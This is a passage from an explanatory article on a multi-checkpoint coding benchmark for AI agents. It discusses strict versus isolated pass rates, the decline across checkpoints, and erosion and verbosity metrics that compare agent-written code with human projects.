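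Some of those 30 failures are earlier mistakes that were never corrected, rather than new code breaking old code. If an agent makes a mistake at the first of five checkpoints and never fixes it, its strict score is zero out of five, even if it does everything else perfectly. Its isolated score could still be four out of five. The strict rate counts one early mistake several times, and the agent gets no test results to alert it to the mistake. To measure only the damage from later changes, researchers would have to count only failures on earlier tests that the program had once passed.

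Agents did worse as the problems progressed. Averaged over the paper's runs, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. It was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the start and 5.4 times at the end, which implies isolated rates of about 26% and 7%. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. Part of the decline may occur because later checkpoints are inherently harder. Giving some agents a clean reference program before the last checkpoint would show how much of the decline comes from their own earlier code.

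#### Whether the code gets worse

Tests can't measure how easy code is to extend, and METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for poor quality. Orlanski and colleagues measured quality in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a weight:

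$$\text{weight} = \text{number of independent paths} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and four with 2 paths each, all 25 lines long. The first function has a weight of 16 × 5 = 80 and the other four have 10 each, so erosion is 80/120, or 0.67. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240.

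Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 human-written Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

They also found that erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code as in the human projects. The two growth rates use different units, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from randomly sampled changes of any size. The difference in average levels doesn't have this problem, although the human projects involved different tasks.

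Newer models have improved on verbosity but not on erosion. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort scores 0.16 for verbosity, slightly below the human average, and 0.56 for erosion. The leaderboard lists more wasteful patterns than the paper did, so the comparison with human code is approximate.

Whether erosion and verbosity cause later failures is less clear. Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid specific bad coding practices, and GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. If eroded code were the main obstacle, the model should have solved more checkpoints, but its strict rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The other two models also wrote cleaner code without improving their strict rates. A history of at most eight checkpoints may be too short to show the benefit of cleaner code, since people usually maintain software for years.
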